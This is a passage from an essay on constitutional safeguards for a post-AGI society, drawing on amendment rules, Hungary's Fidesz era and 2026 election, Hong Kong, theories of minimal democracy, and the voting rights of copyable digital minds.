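A constitution that protects everything equally will be too rigid in some places or too weak in others. Canada's constitution is harder to amend on some subjects than on others. Most major amendments need approval from the federal parliament and from two-thirds of the provinces, which together must have at least half the population. A few need approval from every province, including changes to the makeup of the Supreme Court and to the list of subjects that require unanimity. A post-AGI constitution could leave the income contract to ordinary law, require a supermajority to change the number of legislators, and require votes by two successive parliaments and a referendum to change who commands automated force.

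The tier a change falls into can also depend on its direction. In Sri Lanka, extending the term of the president or parliament beyond six years takes two-thirds of parliament and a referendum, but shortening it doesn't require a referendum. The earlier model supports this approach because it makes damage harder than repair. It works best for rules with a clear direction, such as the length of a term. Egypt's constitution forbade changes to the rules on re-electing the president unless they brought "more guarantees". Amendments in 2019 nevertheless lengthened the president's term from four years to six and allowed Abdel Fattah el-Sisi to run for a third term. The phrase was vague, and nobody with the power to stop the change interpreted it strictly.

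Sunset clauses make a rule expire on a fixed date unless people renew it. They suit grants of power, such as an AI system's authority to set incomes, because inaction then returns the power to the people who gave it. They are dangerous for guarantees, since a deadlocked parliament could end free elections by failing to renew them. A safer version puts the expiry date on the entrenchment, so the guarantee stays in force but becomes easier to amend. Article V of the American constitution did this for a shameful rule, barring any amendment before 1808 to the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. Congress banned the imports as soon as the clause allowed.

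People who benefit from a temporary rule may try to make it permanent. The drafters of Malaysia's constitution originally intended to put a time limit on the special privileges of the Malay majority. After race riots in 1969, Parliament barred changes to those provisions without the consent of the country's traditional rulers, and let the government make it a crime to question them. An expiry date therefore needs at least as much protection as the rule it limits, and no entrenched rule should restrict criticism of itself.

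Under scheduled review, a society regularly asks whether its constitution still works, and nothing lapses if the answer is yes. Thomas Jefferson wanted each generation to write its own constitution, about every 19 years. Under New York's milder rule, voters decide every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention, and in 2017 they refused by a large majority. A fixed date lets reformers raise a problem without the government's permission. But a convention that can rewrite everything gives a popular leader a chance to remove the guarantees, so its proposals should still have to pass the tests for the tiers they affect.

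*Constitutional Handcuffs* argues that absolute entrenchment undermines the popular participation that gives a constitution its meaning, and looks for a way to express a society's deepest commitments without forbidding amendment. One way is to protect an institution's purpose and leave its form open. The clause "Voters can dismiss whoever holds final authority at least once every five years" would allow a change from a president to a parliament, or from paper ballots to a better method. A clause that named the offices and described the ballot paper might be obsolete within decades.

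The drawback is that someone has to decide whether a new form still serves the original purpose, and the German and Honduran rulings show how far judges can shift the meaning of a general phrase. Drafters can limit judges' discretion by attaching a test that outsiders can run. For elections, the test might be whether independent observers can recount the votes and whether the losers can campaign again. For dispersed power, it could be the inspectors' drill with a forbidden order. Legislators could then reorganise the forces as they liked, provided the new arrangement passed the drill before the old one ended.

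## When the list is too short

Founders who protect the right guarantees can still fail if those guarantees rely on something the founders left out. Political scientists and lawyers have long studied a similar question about the minimum a country needs to be a democracy. They didn't have automated states in mind, but their lists have an advantage over any post-AGI core because real governments have already put them under strain.

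### Four minimum lists

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *On Democracy* (2015), names six institutions that a democratic country needs: elected officials, fair and frequent elections, free expression, alternative sources of information, freedom to form associations, and citizenship for nearly all adults. He arrives at the same six whether he looks at what people have demanded when they sought a say in government, at what countries generally called democracies have in common, or at what an imagined country would need to come close to democratic ideals. Later in the book he adds conditions that these institutions need to survive, including a democratic political culture and elected officials' control of the army and police.

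Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, start by asking what makes elections competitive. The result must be uncertain in advance, the losers must accept it, and another election must follow. Like Przeworski, they conclude that meeting these conditions takes political rights and reliable law as well as voting, so they name three "predicates" of democracy: competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law in courts and public offices.

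In *Abusive Judicial Review* (2020), the constitutional lawyers David Landau and Rosalind Dixon compare theories of democracy, the European Union's conditions for new members and the practice of most working democracies. They call the overlap the "democratic minimum core". It consists of free and fair elections, the political rights that make elections meaningful, and institutions independent enough to check the government. They leave out public deliberation and substantive equality because democrats disagree about them.

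The classicist Josiah Ober, in *Demopolis* (2017), asks what democracy needs before anyone adds liberal commitments such as universal human rights or a religiously neutral state. He imagines founders who agree on little except wanting to be safe, fairly prosperous and free of any master. He argues that they would have to govern together and guarantee one another political liberty, political equality and civic dignity, which roughly means nobody may humiliate fellow citizens or treat them as children. Ober's historical model is ancient Athens.

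| | Dahl | Huq and Ginsburg | Landau and Dixon | Ober |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing rulers | Elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections | Competitive elections whose losers give up power | Free and fair elections | Citizens govern together, without a master |
| Criticism and organisation | Free expression; alternative information; free association | Speech, assembly and association | Political rights | Political liberty |
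| Who takes part | Nearly all permanent adult residents | Left largely open | All citizens | Citizens, as equals with civic dignity |
| Courts and officials | No separate item | Rule of law | Independent checks on the government | Rules that bind the citizens' own lawmaking |
| Leaving | No item | No item | No item | People may leave if they reject the founding rules |
| Amending the rules | No item | No item | No item | Founding rules are hard to change |

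All four lists include the freedom to speak and organise, and some form of control over rulers. None includes divided command of armed force as a separate item, probably because every state so far has depended on soldiers who could refuse orders.

The row on who takes part shows that a core that refers only to "voters" leaves open who can vote. Swiss men rejected women's right to vote in national elections in a 1959 referendum and agreed to it only in 1971. Switzerland had elections, courts and a free press throughout, and it corrected the mistake peacefully, but women had to wait until enough men changed their minds. The power to remove rulers therefore has to belong to nearly all adults, or the society will be slow to correct mistakes that hurt only those without a vote.

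### Hungary under Fidesz

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party first won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and governed with one for 14 years in total, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). The table lists some of the main changes it made, in order.

| Date | Change | Was it lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Parliament repeals a rule that four-fifths of its members must agree on how to draft a new constitution | Yes; two-thirds could repeal the rule |
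| 2010 | The governing majority no longer needs other parties to nominate constitutional judges, and the court loses its power to review most budget and tax laws | Yes, by amendment |
| 2010 | A new Media Council, whose members Fidesz has chosen, regulates broadcasters and the press | Mostly; the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the law in 2011 |
| April 2011 | Parliament adopts a new constitution with only the governing parties' votes | Yes |
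| 2011–12 | Parliament lowers judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | No; Hungary's Constitutional Court and the EU's Court of Justice both ruled against it in 2012 |
| December 2011 | A new electoral law redraws the districts and increases the winner's advantage | Yes |
| 2013 | Parliament writes into the constitution several rules that the court had struck down | Yes, by amendment |
| 2018 | Friendly owners give more than 400 media outlets to one foundation, and the government exempts the deal from competition review | Yes; the Constitutional Court upheld the exemption in 2020 |

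Nothing protected the four-fifths rule itself, which is the same gap found in the American and New Zealand constitutions. The order of events also mattered. Before passing the electoral law, Fidesz gained control over appointments to the Constitutional Court and narrowed what the court could review. The EU court's ruling on judges' retirement came too late for most of the judges affected, because the government had already filled their posts.

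Fidesz also changed who could easily vote. Dixon and Landau's *Constitutions and Abusive Electoral Regulation* describes how Parliament opened citizenship, and with it the vote, to many ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who tended to support the government. Parliament made voting harder for citizens who had moved abroad, and those in Western Europe tended to oppose the government. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 45 per cent of the vote.

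In 2014, a cautious observer could still have ticked every item on Dahl's list for Hungary. Hungarians elected their officials, founded parties and read critical websites. Dahl's full wording is stricter, since it requires fair elections and information that no single political group controls, but fairness and control are matters of degree. A drafter can use a short list to identify what to look for, but not to determine how much of it is enough.

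### What the 2026 election showed

On 12 April 2026, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that the result almost mirrored the previous election. In 2022 Fidesz won 54 per cent of the vote and 67.8 per cent of the seats. In 2026 Tisza won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, while Fidesz won 38 per cent of the vote and 26 per cent of the seats. Turnout rose from 69.6 to 79 per cent. Orbán left office and chose not to sit in the new parliament.

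Six years earlier, the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that measures democracy, had concluded that Hungary was no longer a democracy. By Popper's criterion it still was one, because its people removed their government without bloodshed. Both judgments are partly right. Hungarians kept the power to remove their rulers, but for 16 years they could use it only by overcoming rules and media that favoured the government.

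A simple majority would not have let Tisza correct much. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats and needed 133 to amend the constitution, but if seats had matched votes, it would have had about 107. With 107 it could have governed, but judges, prosecutors and media regulators whom Fidesz had appointed for long terms could have obstructed it for years. Tisza got its two-thirds because it benefited from the winner's advantage that Fidesz had strengthened, and a society can't count on that kind of luck.

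Hungary also had outside help. n-tv's *Magyar will "Orbans Marionetten" aus dem Amt jagen und neue Verfassung* (2026) reports that the European Union, to which Hungary belonged, withheld part of its funding over suspected corruption. Hungarians could also read foreign news and work abroad. A post-AGI government rich enough to do without foreign money would feel much less of this pressure.

The new government has used its majority quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms, which in practice stops Orbán from returning to the post (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). The limit will also apply to Magyar (Bayer, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*, 2026). In July Parliament set age limits for constitutional judges and limited how long its own members may serve (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). It also voted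 to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected (Euronews, *Hungarian parliament removes President Tamás Sulyok from office*, 2026).

Heitzer (2026), in *Ungarn*, writes that Magyar is dismantling Orbán's system with its own tools. Many Hungarians support the effort, but Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, reports that analysts fear a backlash. According to HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026), Tisza also plans a more proportional electoral system, so that one party can't so easily win a constitutional majority. That would make it harder for another party to do what Fidesz did. If the change comes after Tisza has rewritten the constitution, it would also make Tisza's own mistakes harder to undo.

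### Hong Kong

Before 2020 Hong Kong had a lively press, respected courts and an open border, but its voters, unlike Hungary's, could not vote out their government. A committee of about 1,200 people chose the chief executive, whom Beijing then appointed, and only half of the legislature's 70 seats represented ordinary geographical districts.

For a time, protest in Hong Kong partly substituted for elections. In 2003, after about half a million people marched against a national security bill, the government dropped it. In 2019, after huge marches and months of unrest that turned violent, the government withdrew a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Protesters could sometimes stop a new law, but they couldn't replace the people who had proposed it. In 2014 they occupied major roads for 79 days to demand a free vote for chief executive and won no concession. In November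 2019, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils, but the councils had little power and the chief executive stayed in office.

On 30 June 2020, Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without a vote in the city's legislature. The chief executive designates the judges who may hear cases under the law, and Beijing has the final say on what it means. In January 2021, police arrested more than 50 people over an unofficial primary election for opposition candidates, and a court later jailed 45 of them. *Apple Daily*, the leading pro-democracy newspaper, closed in June 2021 after the authorities froze its assets. Beijing also cut the number of directly elected legislators to 20 out of 90 and required every candidate to pass a loyalty check.

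The right to leave survived. Britain opened a new visa route in January 2021, and well over 100,000 people used it to move there. They escaped the new laws, but the opposition lost much of its support when they left.

Hong Kong is an imperfect test of liberties without elections, because its real ruler was a government outside the territory, which could have overruled even an elected chief executive. Hong Kong's liberties lasted 23 years after the handover from Britain, so liberties without elections don't always fail quickly. But they were never full guarantees, because those in power could suspend them, and when Beijing decided to do so, the people of Hong Kong had no peaceful way to stop it.

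### How small changes add up

Huq and Ginsburg distinguish two ways democracies fail. In authoritarian reversion, a democracy ends almost at once, through a coup or a misused state of emergency. In constitutional retrogression, elections, political rights and the rule of law decay together through many small changes. They cite a 2011 study by Gero Erdmann that found 52 cases of democratic decline over 30 years, only five of which went from democracy to authoritarian rule.

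Gradual decline is hard to catch by checking changes against a list one at a time, because the damage comes from how they work together. A government can defend each change on its own. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls the resulting state a "Frankenstate", stitched together from parts that work well enough in other countries. Many democracies let politicians choose judges, many have electoral systems that favour large parties, and many regulate the media.

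Suppose a government tries to rig an election, and the press, the courts, the election office and the opposition each have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. If their chances are independent, the attempt succeeds only when all four fail, which happens 0.16 per cent of the time. If the government first weakens them one by one, so that each has only a 50 per cent chance, the attempt succeeds 6.25 per cent of the time, again assuming independence.

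| Safeguards weakened | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 2.5% |
| One | 0.4% | 6% |
| Two | 1% | 15% |
| Three | 2.5% | 33% |
| Four | 6.25% | 64% |

Weakening any one safeguard adds about a quarter of a percentage point to the chance of success. Assessing the four changes separately and adding up the results would give a total risk of about 1.1 per cent, but the risk with all four is more than five times as high. Real safeguards also depend on one another, so the true figure could be even higher. For example, a court is less likely to act if no newspaper has reported the problem.

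The same thing could happen in the society that pays everyone an income. The government might try to save money by moving the complaints office into the ministry that runs the payments, protect privacy by restricting access to payment records, and reduce misinformation by requiring AI advisers to rely on official figures when people ask about incomes. Each reform has a respectable reason, but together they would leave nobody outside the ministry able to show that shared households receive too little.

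Not every combination of big changes is a retrogression. During the New Deal of the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt greatly expanded the federal government and tried to add sympathetic judges to the Supreme Court. He later broke the custom that presidents serve only two terms. Huq and Ginsburg accept that the court plan was a low point for the rule of law, but they don't count the New Deal as retrogression, because Roosevelt's opponents could still speak, organise and compete for votes.

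### Who decides what counts as abuse?

If the harm lies in the combination, someone has to judge the combination, and Tushnet doubts that anyone can do this without taking sides. He imagines a party that wins an election on an "ambitious reform agenda" but has only a few years before the next one, and whose programme may be blocked by judges appointed under its predecessors. It might speed up lawmaking or replace the judges in good faith, but a party that wanted to stay in power forever might do the same. Observers therefore have to judge the party's intent, and Tushnet thinks they will end up asking whether they like its policies.

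Tushnet gives the example of a dispute in Poland. In October 2015, shortly before an election, the outgoing parliament appointed five judges to the constitutional court, although two of the seats would not open until December. The Law and Justice party won the election and refused to accept any of the five. Critics called the refusal an attack on the court, but the court itself held that the two December appointments were invalid. Tushnet can imagine an argument that the improper appointments tainted the other three, though he doesn't know whether Polish law supports it. He also worries that foreign scholars learn about such cases mainly from the government's opponents.

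Dixon and Landau (2021), in *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing*, reply that observers can look at four kinds of evidence besides the government's policies: whether leaders do what they say, whether they have avoided the usual procedures, how all the changes fit together, and what other democracies do. The table applies this approach to both Hungarian governments, although Dixon and Landau wrote long before Tisza took office.

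| Evidence | Fidesz after 2010 | Tisza in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Words and deeds | Barely mentioned a new constitution in its campaign | Promised to dismantle Orbán's system, and is doing so |
| Procedure | Used private members' bills, which reduced the opposition's role | Amends the constitution at speed, but has put questions to European legal advisers |
| The whole package | Courts, media and voting rules all moved in its favour | Removes its opponents' appointees, but limits its own leader's time in office and plans a voting system that would cost a party like itself seats |
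| Other democracies | Most parts had precedents abroad | Few other democracies limit prime ministers' terms |

On this evidence Tisza looks better than Fidesz, mainly because some of its changes would reduce its own power. But the electoral reform is still only a plan, and removing a president partway through a term sets a precedent that a later majority could use. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's legal advisory body, will consider questions from both Sulyok and the government on 11 and 12 December (Sereg, 2026, *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*).

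Tushnet's objection is strong against anyone who accuses a government of bad faith. It matters less for correctability, because a change that stops voters from removing the government does the same harm whether or not the government meant well. We can instead ask whether today's opposition could still win an election, take office and reverse the change. Fidesz's electoral law made this harder for every rival party. Tisza's term limit keeps one rival leader out of one office but leaves his party free to win under someone else.

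Some disputes remain even when we look at effects. Tushnet points out that popular policies also help a government win elections, as when Brazil's *bolsa família* payments to poor families strengthened the Workers' Party. Dixon and Landau distinguish persuading voters from changing the rules so that a party tends to win whatever voters think. They also treat benefits that reward supporters and punish opponents as a warning sign. A post-AGI government would be persuading voters if it raised everyone's income before an election, but threatening them if it paid less in districts that had voted against it.

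Landau and Dixon admit that sometimes people can tell only in hindsight whether a change has damaged democracy. Hungarians could wait to find out because they could still vote the government out. A society can't wait that long to judge a change in who commands automated force, so it has to examine the change before it takes effect.

### Would voters defend the guarantees?

In a 1954 lecture, Popper argued that institutions need traditions to support them, and that without these they can serve the opposite of their purpose. A parliamentary opposition, for example, is supposed to stop the majority from stealing taxpayers' money, but he remembered a country in south-eastern Europe where the opposition had taken a share of the stolen money.

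The political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how far voters have such a tradition in *Democracy in America?* (2020). They asked 1,691 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature, and varied the candidates' parties, policies and personal details at random. They also randomly gave some candidates an undemocratic position, such as ignoring rulings by judges from the other party or closing polling stations in areas that supported that party. The random assignment let them measure how many votes candidates lost by holding each position.

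Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7 per cent of the vote on average. In match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates belong to different parties and disagree on policy, the loss fell to 3.5 per cent. Only about 13 per cent of respondents were willing to vote for the other party because their own party's candidate took such a position. Democrats and Republicans behaved alike, while independents and moderates were more willing to punish undemocratic candidates.

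Choices between imaginary candidates may not match how people actually vote, so Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The day before a 2017 election for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, which let the researchers compare votes cast before and after the news. Gianforte lost some support in moderate precincts but hardly any in strongly partisan ones, and he won.

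Even if a penalty of 3.5 points had moved that share of voters from Fidesz to the main opposition in Hungary's 2022 election, Fidesz would still have led by about 10 points. Its vote then fell by 16 points in four years, far more than dislike of undemocratic behaviour alone would explain, judging by the American experiment. Prices, corruption and poor public services had given people other reasons to want a change. Magyar was also a former Fidesz member who led a centre-right party, so conservative voters could punish the government without voting for the left. Voters seem to defend the rules best when they have to give up little else to do so, which is a practical reason to protect the freedom to found new parties.

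V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025*, which covers the years up to 2024, counted 45 countries moving towards autocracy and 19 moving towards democracy. Of the 45, 27 had been democracies when their decline began, and only nine still were. Of the parts of democracy that V-Dem measures, freedom of expression was getting worse in the most countries (44). This suggests that governments usually attack criticism early, while elections continue.

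Recovery is more common than those figures imply. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, who also work with V-Dem's data, finds that about half of the periods of decline since 1900 ended in a turn back towards democracy. Over the past 30 years, the share was 73 per cent. Some of these countries had stopped being democracies before they recovered, so the two sets of figures don't conflict.

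Popper was therefore right that written guarantees need support, but ordinary voters supply less of it than he might have hoped. Much of the rest has to come from judges who rule against the government, officials who count votes honestly and leaders who leave office when they lose. A constitution can't make people adopt these habits, but it can make the habits less risky, for instance by protecting judges from dismissal and losers from revenge. If AI systems take over the work of judges and officials, the systems' designers will have to decide which of these habits to build in, and voters will need a way to check that the designers have done so.

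### Which guarantees depend on which

The cases show which guarantees rely on one another. In the table, independent courts and neutral vote counting belong to dispersed power.

| Guarantee | What it relies on | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Power to remove rulers | Criticism and organisation; honest counting; forces that won't keep a loser in office | Elections continue, but the government can hardly lose |
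| Freedom to criticise and organise | Courts that protect critics; rulers whom voters can remove | It lasts only as long as rulers tolerate it, as in Hong Kong |
| Dispersed power | Regular changes of ruler; a press that reports who controls what; rules that a temporary majority can't rewrite | One party gradually appoints everyone, as in Hungary |
| Procedure for amendments | Fair elections, so that an amending majority reflects real support | A minority of voters can rewrite the constitution |
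| Right to leave | An open border and somewhere to go | People stay, or leave at great risk, as in East Germany |

The power to remove rulers, the freedom to criticise and dispersed power each rely on the other two. Huq and Ginsburg describe how this mutual dependence can sustain itself. Rights make losing an election less frightening, and parties that expect to lose sometimes have a reason to protect the courts, because they will need that protection in opposition.

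Losing one guarantee can also weaken the other two, but usually with a delay. Huq and Ginsburg cite Indonesia as having real electoral competition despite weak rule of law. A society that loses one of the three guarantees may therefore have years to win it back using the other two. Automation could shorten that time. To replace officials, Fidesz had to wait for their terms to end or pass laws to push them out, and some of them went to court. A government that ran its courts and offices with AI could use one software update to change how they all behaved.

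Dropping any of these three eventually puts the others at risk. A special procedure for amendments is also needed, because it stops a bare majority from abolishing the rest. The right to leave is the only one of the five that the others don't rely on, which agrees with its earlier result in the subtraction test. Removing it for that reason would still be a mistake, because when Hong Kong lost its other freedoms, leaving was the main protection its people had left.

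## When the list is too long

Every guarantee takes a decision away from later voters. Founders who have studied Hungary will be tempted to go beyond the minimum and also protect a public broadcaster, a share of the budget for schools or a ceiling on private fortunes, each of which might have hindered Orbán. But if they protect enough conditions, they will do what they set out to avoid, which is to design one particular kind of society and make it hard to change.

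### How a core grows

People usually argue for a longer list one precondition at a time. Voters can't judge a government without information, and they can't do much with information unless they have some education. Hungry children learn badly, so education depends on family income, and income is of limited use without a home or medical care. Anyone who accepts elections then seems bound to accept all these other guarantees too.

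The US Supreme Court faced this argument in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973). Edgewood, a poor and mostly Mexican American school district in Texas, had $356 per pupil, while nearby Alamo Heights had $594. Edgewood parents argued that children need education to speak and vote effectively, so a constitution that protects speech and voting should protect education too. The court rejected their argument 5–4. The majority asked how education differed from food and shelter, since hungry and homeless people probably take little part in politics either. It left open whether the constitution might protect some minimum of schooling.

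German judges have gone further. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to a subsistence income from human dignity and the principle of the social state, which no amendment may change. *The freedom of future people* (Schmidt, 2023) describes a later ruling against a German climate law that left too much of the cut in emissions to future years. The court reasoned that this would restrict people's freedom later, so the guarantee of freedom came to include a timetable for cutting emissions.

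The demand for longer lists comes partly from experience. In *Democratic Conditions*, the legal scholar Barry Sullivan (2019) cites interviews with rural Americans who could vote but thought that Washington listened only to big cities, big farmers and big business. People who feel this way have reason to doubt that the right to vote is enough.

A chain of preconditions is less likely to be right than any single step in it. If each of five steps has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole chain has a 59 per cent chance. At 80 per cent a step, the chance falls to 33 per cent. Many steps also treat something that improves correction as something correction needs. India held its first general election with universal suffrage in 1951–52, when fewer than one Indian in five could read. Most still could not in 1977, when voters ended Indira Gandhi's emergency. Britain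 gave the vote to many working-class men in towns in 1867, and Parliament began building a national system of elementary schools for England and Wales three years later. Education makes voters better at judging governments, but people with very little education have corrected serious mistakes, including a lack of schools.

This suggests that something can stay off the list and in ordinary law if people who lack it could win it by using the guarantees already listed. They may have to wait, though. Edgewood's side did not win until 1989, and it won then only because the Texas constitution has a clause about schools.

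Some needs can't wait for the next election. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons point to an often overlooked remark by the political philosopher John Rawls, who put one principle ahead of all his others. It requires a society to meet citizens' basic needs, at least as far as necessary for them to understand and use their rights. This threshold would justify guaranteeing food and shelter, but not a comfortable income.

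After AGI, the state may be most people's only source of money, and a government that could stop its critics' payments would have little need to censor them. Such selective cuts threaten correction more than low payments do, because voters on low incomes can still elect a party that promises more, while a critic with no income may have to give up politics to survive. The core could therefore forbid officials to cut anyone's income for political reasons, guarantee everyone a subsistence income, and leave the rest to parliament. The same ban could cover schools, housing and medical care, replacing a long list of guaranteed benefits.

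### The judge as referee

The constitutional lawyer John Hart Ely offered a more general way to keep the list short in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978). He argued that unelected judges should overrule elected legislators only to protect the process by which people choose their values, and should leave the choice itself to voters. Judges would then act like a referee, who steps in when one team gains an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team scores.

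Ely thought the process could fail in two ways. Those in office may block political change to stay in power. Or a majority may keep rewarding itself at the expense of a minority whose support it doesn't need, even though everyone can vote. Shared households, at 3 per cent of the population, are an obvious candidate for this treatment.

One remedy is to tie the fate of weak groups to that of strong ones. An American state may not treat visitors from other states worse than its own residents. Visitors can't vote there, but legislators can't hurt them without also hurting residents who can. In 1819 the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland tax on banks that the state had not chartered, but it said Maryland could still charge the bank in the case the same property tax as everyone else. A post-AGI society could require one published income formula for every household, including those of ministers.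 This would not help shared households if no minister lived in one. Because tying groups together can fail in this way, Ely also wanted judges to look closely at laws that burden groups that habitually lose.

Ely also argued that Americans had tried to freeze particular values in their Constitution and failed. The original text protected slavery, which ended only after a civil war. The Eighteenth Amendment banned alcohol, and voters had it repealed fourteen years later. By his count, five of the eleven amendments since 1913 had extended the right to vote. But in 2008 the Supreme Court upheld an individual right to bear arms, which Ely had listed among the values that judges had arguably read out of the Constitution. He also accepted that the ban on slavery protects a substantive value, because it would be artificial to say that slavery is wrong only because slaves can't take part in politics.

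### Tribe's reply

Laurence Tribe, another constitutional lawyer, attacked this approach in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories* (1980). He pointed out that the Constitution openly protects substantive things such as religious freedom and private property. He also argued that judges can't recognise a failure of process without some view of what people are owed. A law against stealing burdens pickpockets, who lose every legislative vote on the subject, just as a law against the Mass would burden Catholics. Most people think only the Catholics deserve a court's help, because people have a right to worship and no right to steal. That reason doesn't come from the voting process. Tribe added that participation matters because of deeper values, such as human dignity, which also support other rights.

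Ely had already answered part of this criticism. He wrote that people may call participation a value if they like, but judges can enforce it in support of representative government, and are well placed to do so because they don't have to win elections. His reply addresses the charge of inconsistency but doesn't explain the example of the pickpockets.

The drafters of a minimal core are in a better position than Ely because they don't have to claim neutrality. They can admit that the core rests on one value, the ability to undo mistakes, and judge each rule by whether it serves that value. But a thin core gives people weaker protection. A majority could ban the Mass as long as Catholics could still criticise the ban, organise, vote and leave. The mistake could be corrected, but people might live under the ban for decades.

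Dahl took a middle position in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He treated some rights, such as free speech and free association, as part of the democratic process itself. A majority that abolishes them can't appeal to democracy, because its decisions get their authority from that process. Dahl distinguished these rights from goods outside the process, including some that the process needs to work well. He doubted that unelected guardians would protect such goods better than voters over the long run.

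In *Democratic Rights* (2007), the political theorist Corey Brettschneider argues for protecting more. He holds that majority votes deserve respect because democracy treats citizens as equals who rule themselves. He argues that some results of a fair vote violate the same ideal, for example when a majority criminalises private sexual conduct between consenting adults or leaves citizens destitute. He accepts that democracy loses something whenever a court overrules a fair vote, so the case for overruling it has to outweigh that loss.

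Brettschneider's view would protect the Catholics at once. But equal status is so broad an idea that people could use it to justify most of the preconditions a short list leaves out. Dahl's line fits the purpose of a core better, because people need the rights that are part of the process to recover everything else. His view still requires an account of whose process it is.

### A vote can't settle who votes

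Suppose a town has 60 voters and 50 residents without a vote, and it holds a referendum on giving those residents the vote. The 60 voters reject the proposal by 35 to 25. If the 50 had taken part and all voted yes, it would have passed by 75 to 35. A clear majority of each electorate supports that electorate's own membership, and no further vote can decide between them, because someone would first have to decide who could take part.

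The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people should define its own membership. Dahl objected that a ruling party could then define itself as the people and call the result a democracy. He proposed including all adults subject to the laws, except temporary visitors and people shown to be incapable of taking part. This is a substantive judgement, and even a minimal set of guarantees has to include one like it.

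Dahl's rule works fairly well for humans, partly because nobody can produce adults quickly. A party that wanted to breed supporters would have to wait 18 years, and many of the children would disagree with their parents.

### One owner and 100 million copies

Digital minds can be copied quickly, and the copies can share the same loyalties. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives every digital mind an equal vote. An owner who runs 100,000,001 copies of one loyal mind can then outvote all the human voters. With enough computers, an owner who started with one copy and doubled the number every day could reach that total in 27 days. No one would have to cheat, since each copy would sincerely prefer the owner's candidate.

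In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) take seriously the possibility that digital minds could matter morally as much as people do, or more. They defend the principle that two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Yet in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), they conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

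To see whether a restriction is fair, they ask whether people would accept it for themselves. If humans could copy themselves, they would probably not let elections be decided by who could afford the most copies. They might make people share their one vote with any copies they created, and the same rule could apply to digital minds. The two philosophers also suggest limiting the political power of illegal copies to reduce the incentive to make them.

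The table compares four possible rules for the owner in the example.

| Rule | Votes held by the copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each mind | 100,000,001 | One owner controls every election |
| Copies share their creator's vote | Less than 1 in total | Copies that have grown into different individuals have almost no say |
| One vote each, but permits limit new minds to 1% of the electorate a year | At most 1 million in the first year | Whoever issues the permits can choose future voters |
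| No votes for digital minds | 0 | Copies depend entirely on human goodwill |

If the number of humans stayed the same, new minds under the permit rule would take about 70 years to equal the original 100 million voters, which would give people time to notice a problem. But in *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, an online discussion of a society of emulated human brains, one commenter objects that giving every copy a vote would lead to a huge artificial restriction on legal copying. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* raises a more fundamental doubt, that Bostrom and Shulman are adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world where its basic concepts may no longer apply. If minds can merge, pause and split, it may be unclear how many voters there are.

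The same problem affects the state income. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if every copy could claim an equal payment, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live. They suggest making creators post a bond large enough to support any mind they make, or rationing the right to make one. They also expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. For a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, the four years between elections would feel like 4,000 years.

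They also suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. They admit that it may be wrong to design someone's preferences to secure their consent. Doing so also puts a society's correctability at risk, because voters who can never reconsider a rule can't help repair it. One safeguard they mention would reduce this danger by letting earlier saved versions of a mind watch the effects of a change to it and then approve or veto the change.

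Without choosing among these schemes, the core could say that nobody may gain political power by creating voters, and that any mind subject to the laws must be able to argue for its right to vote before a body its owner doesn't control. Legislators could then choose between shared votes and permits, and change their minds if the first choice went badly. These rules are more substantive than a purely procedural core would allow, but without them an owner could lawfully capture all the other guarantees.

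### When survival is at stake

Survival is the hardest precondition to reject, since a society that no longer exists can't correct anything. Porter and Gibbons use survival to question an equal vote, one of the most widely accepted guarantees.

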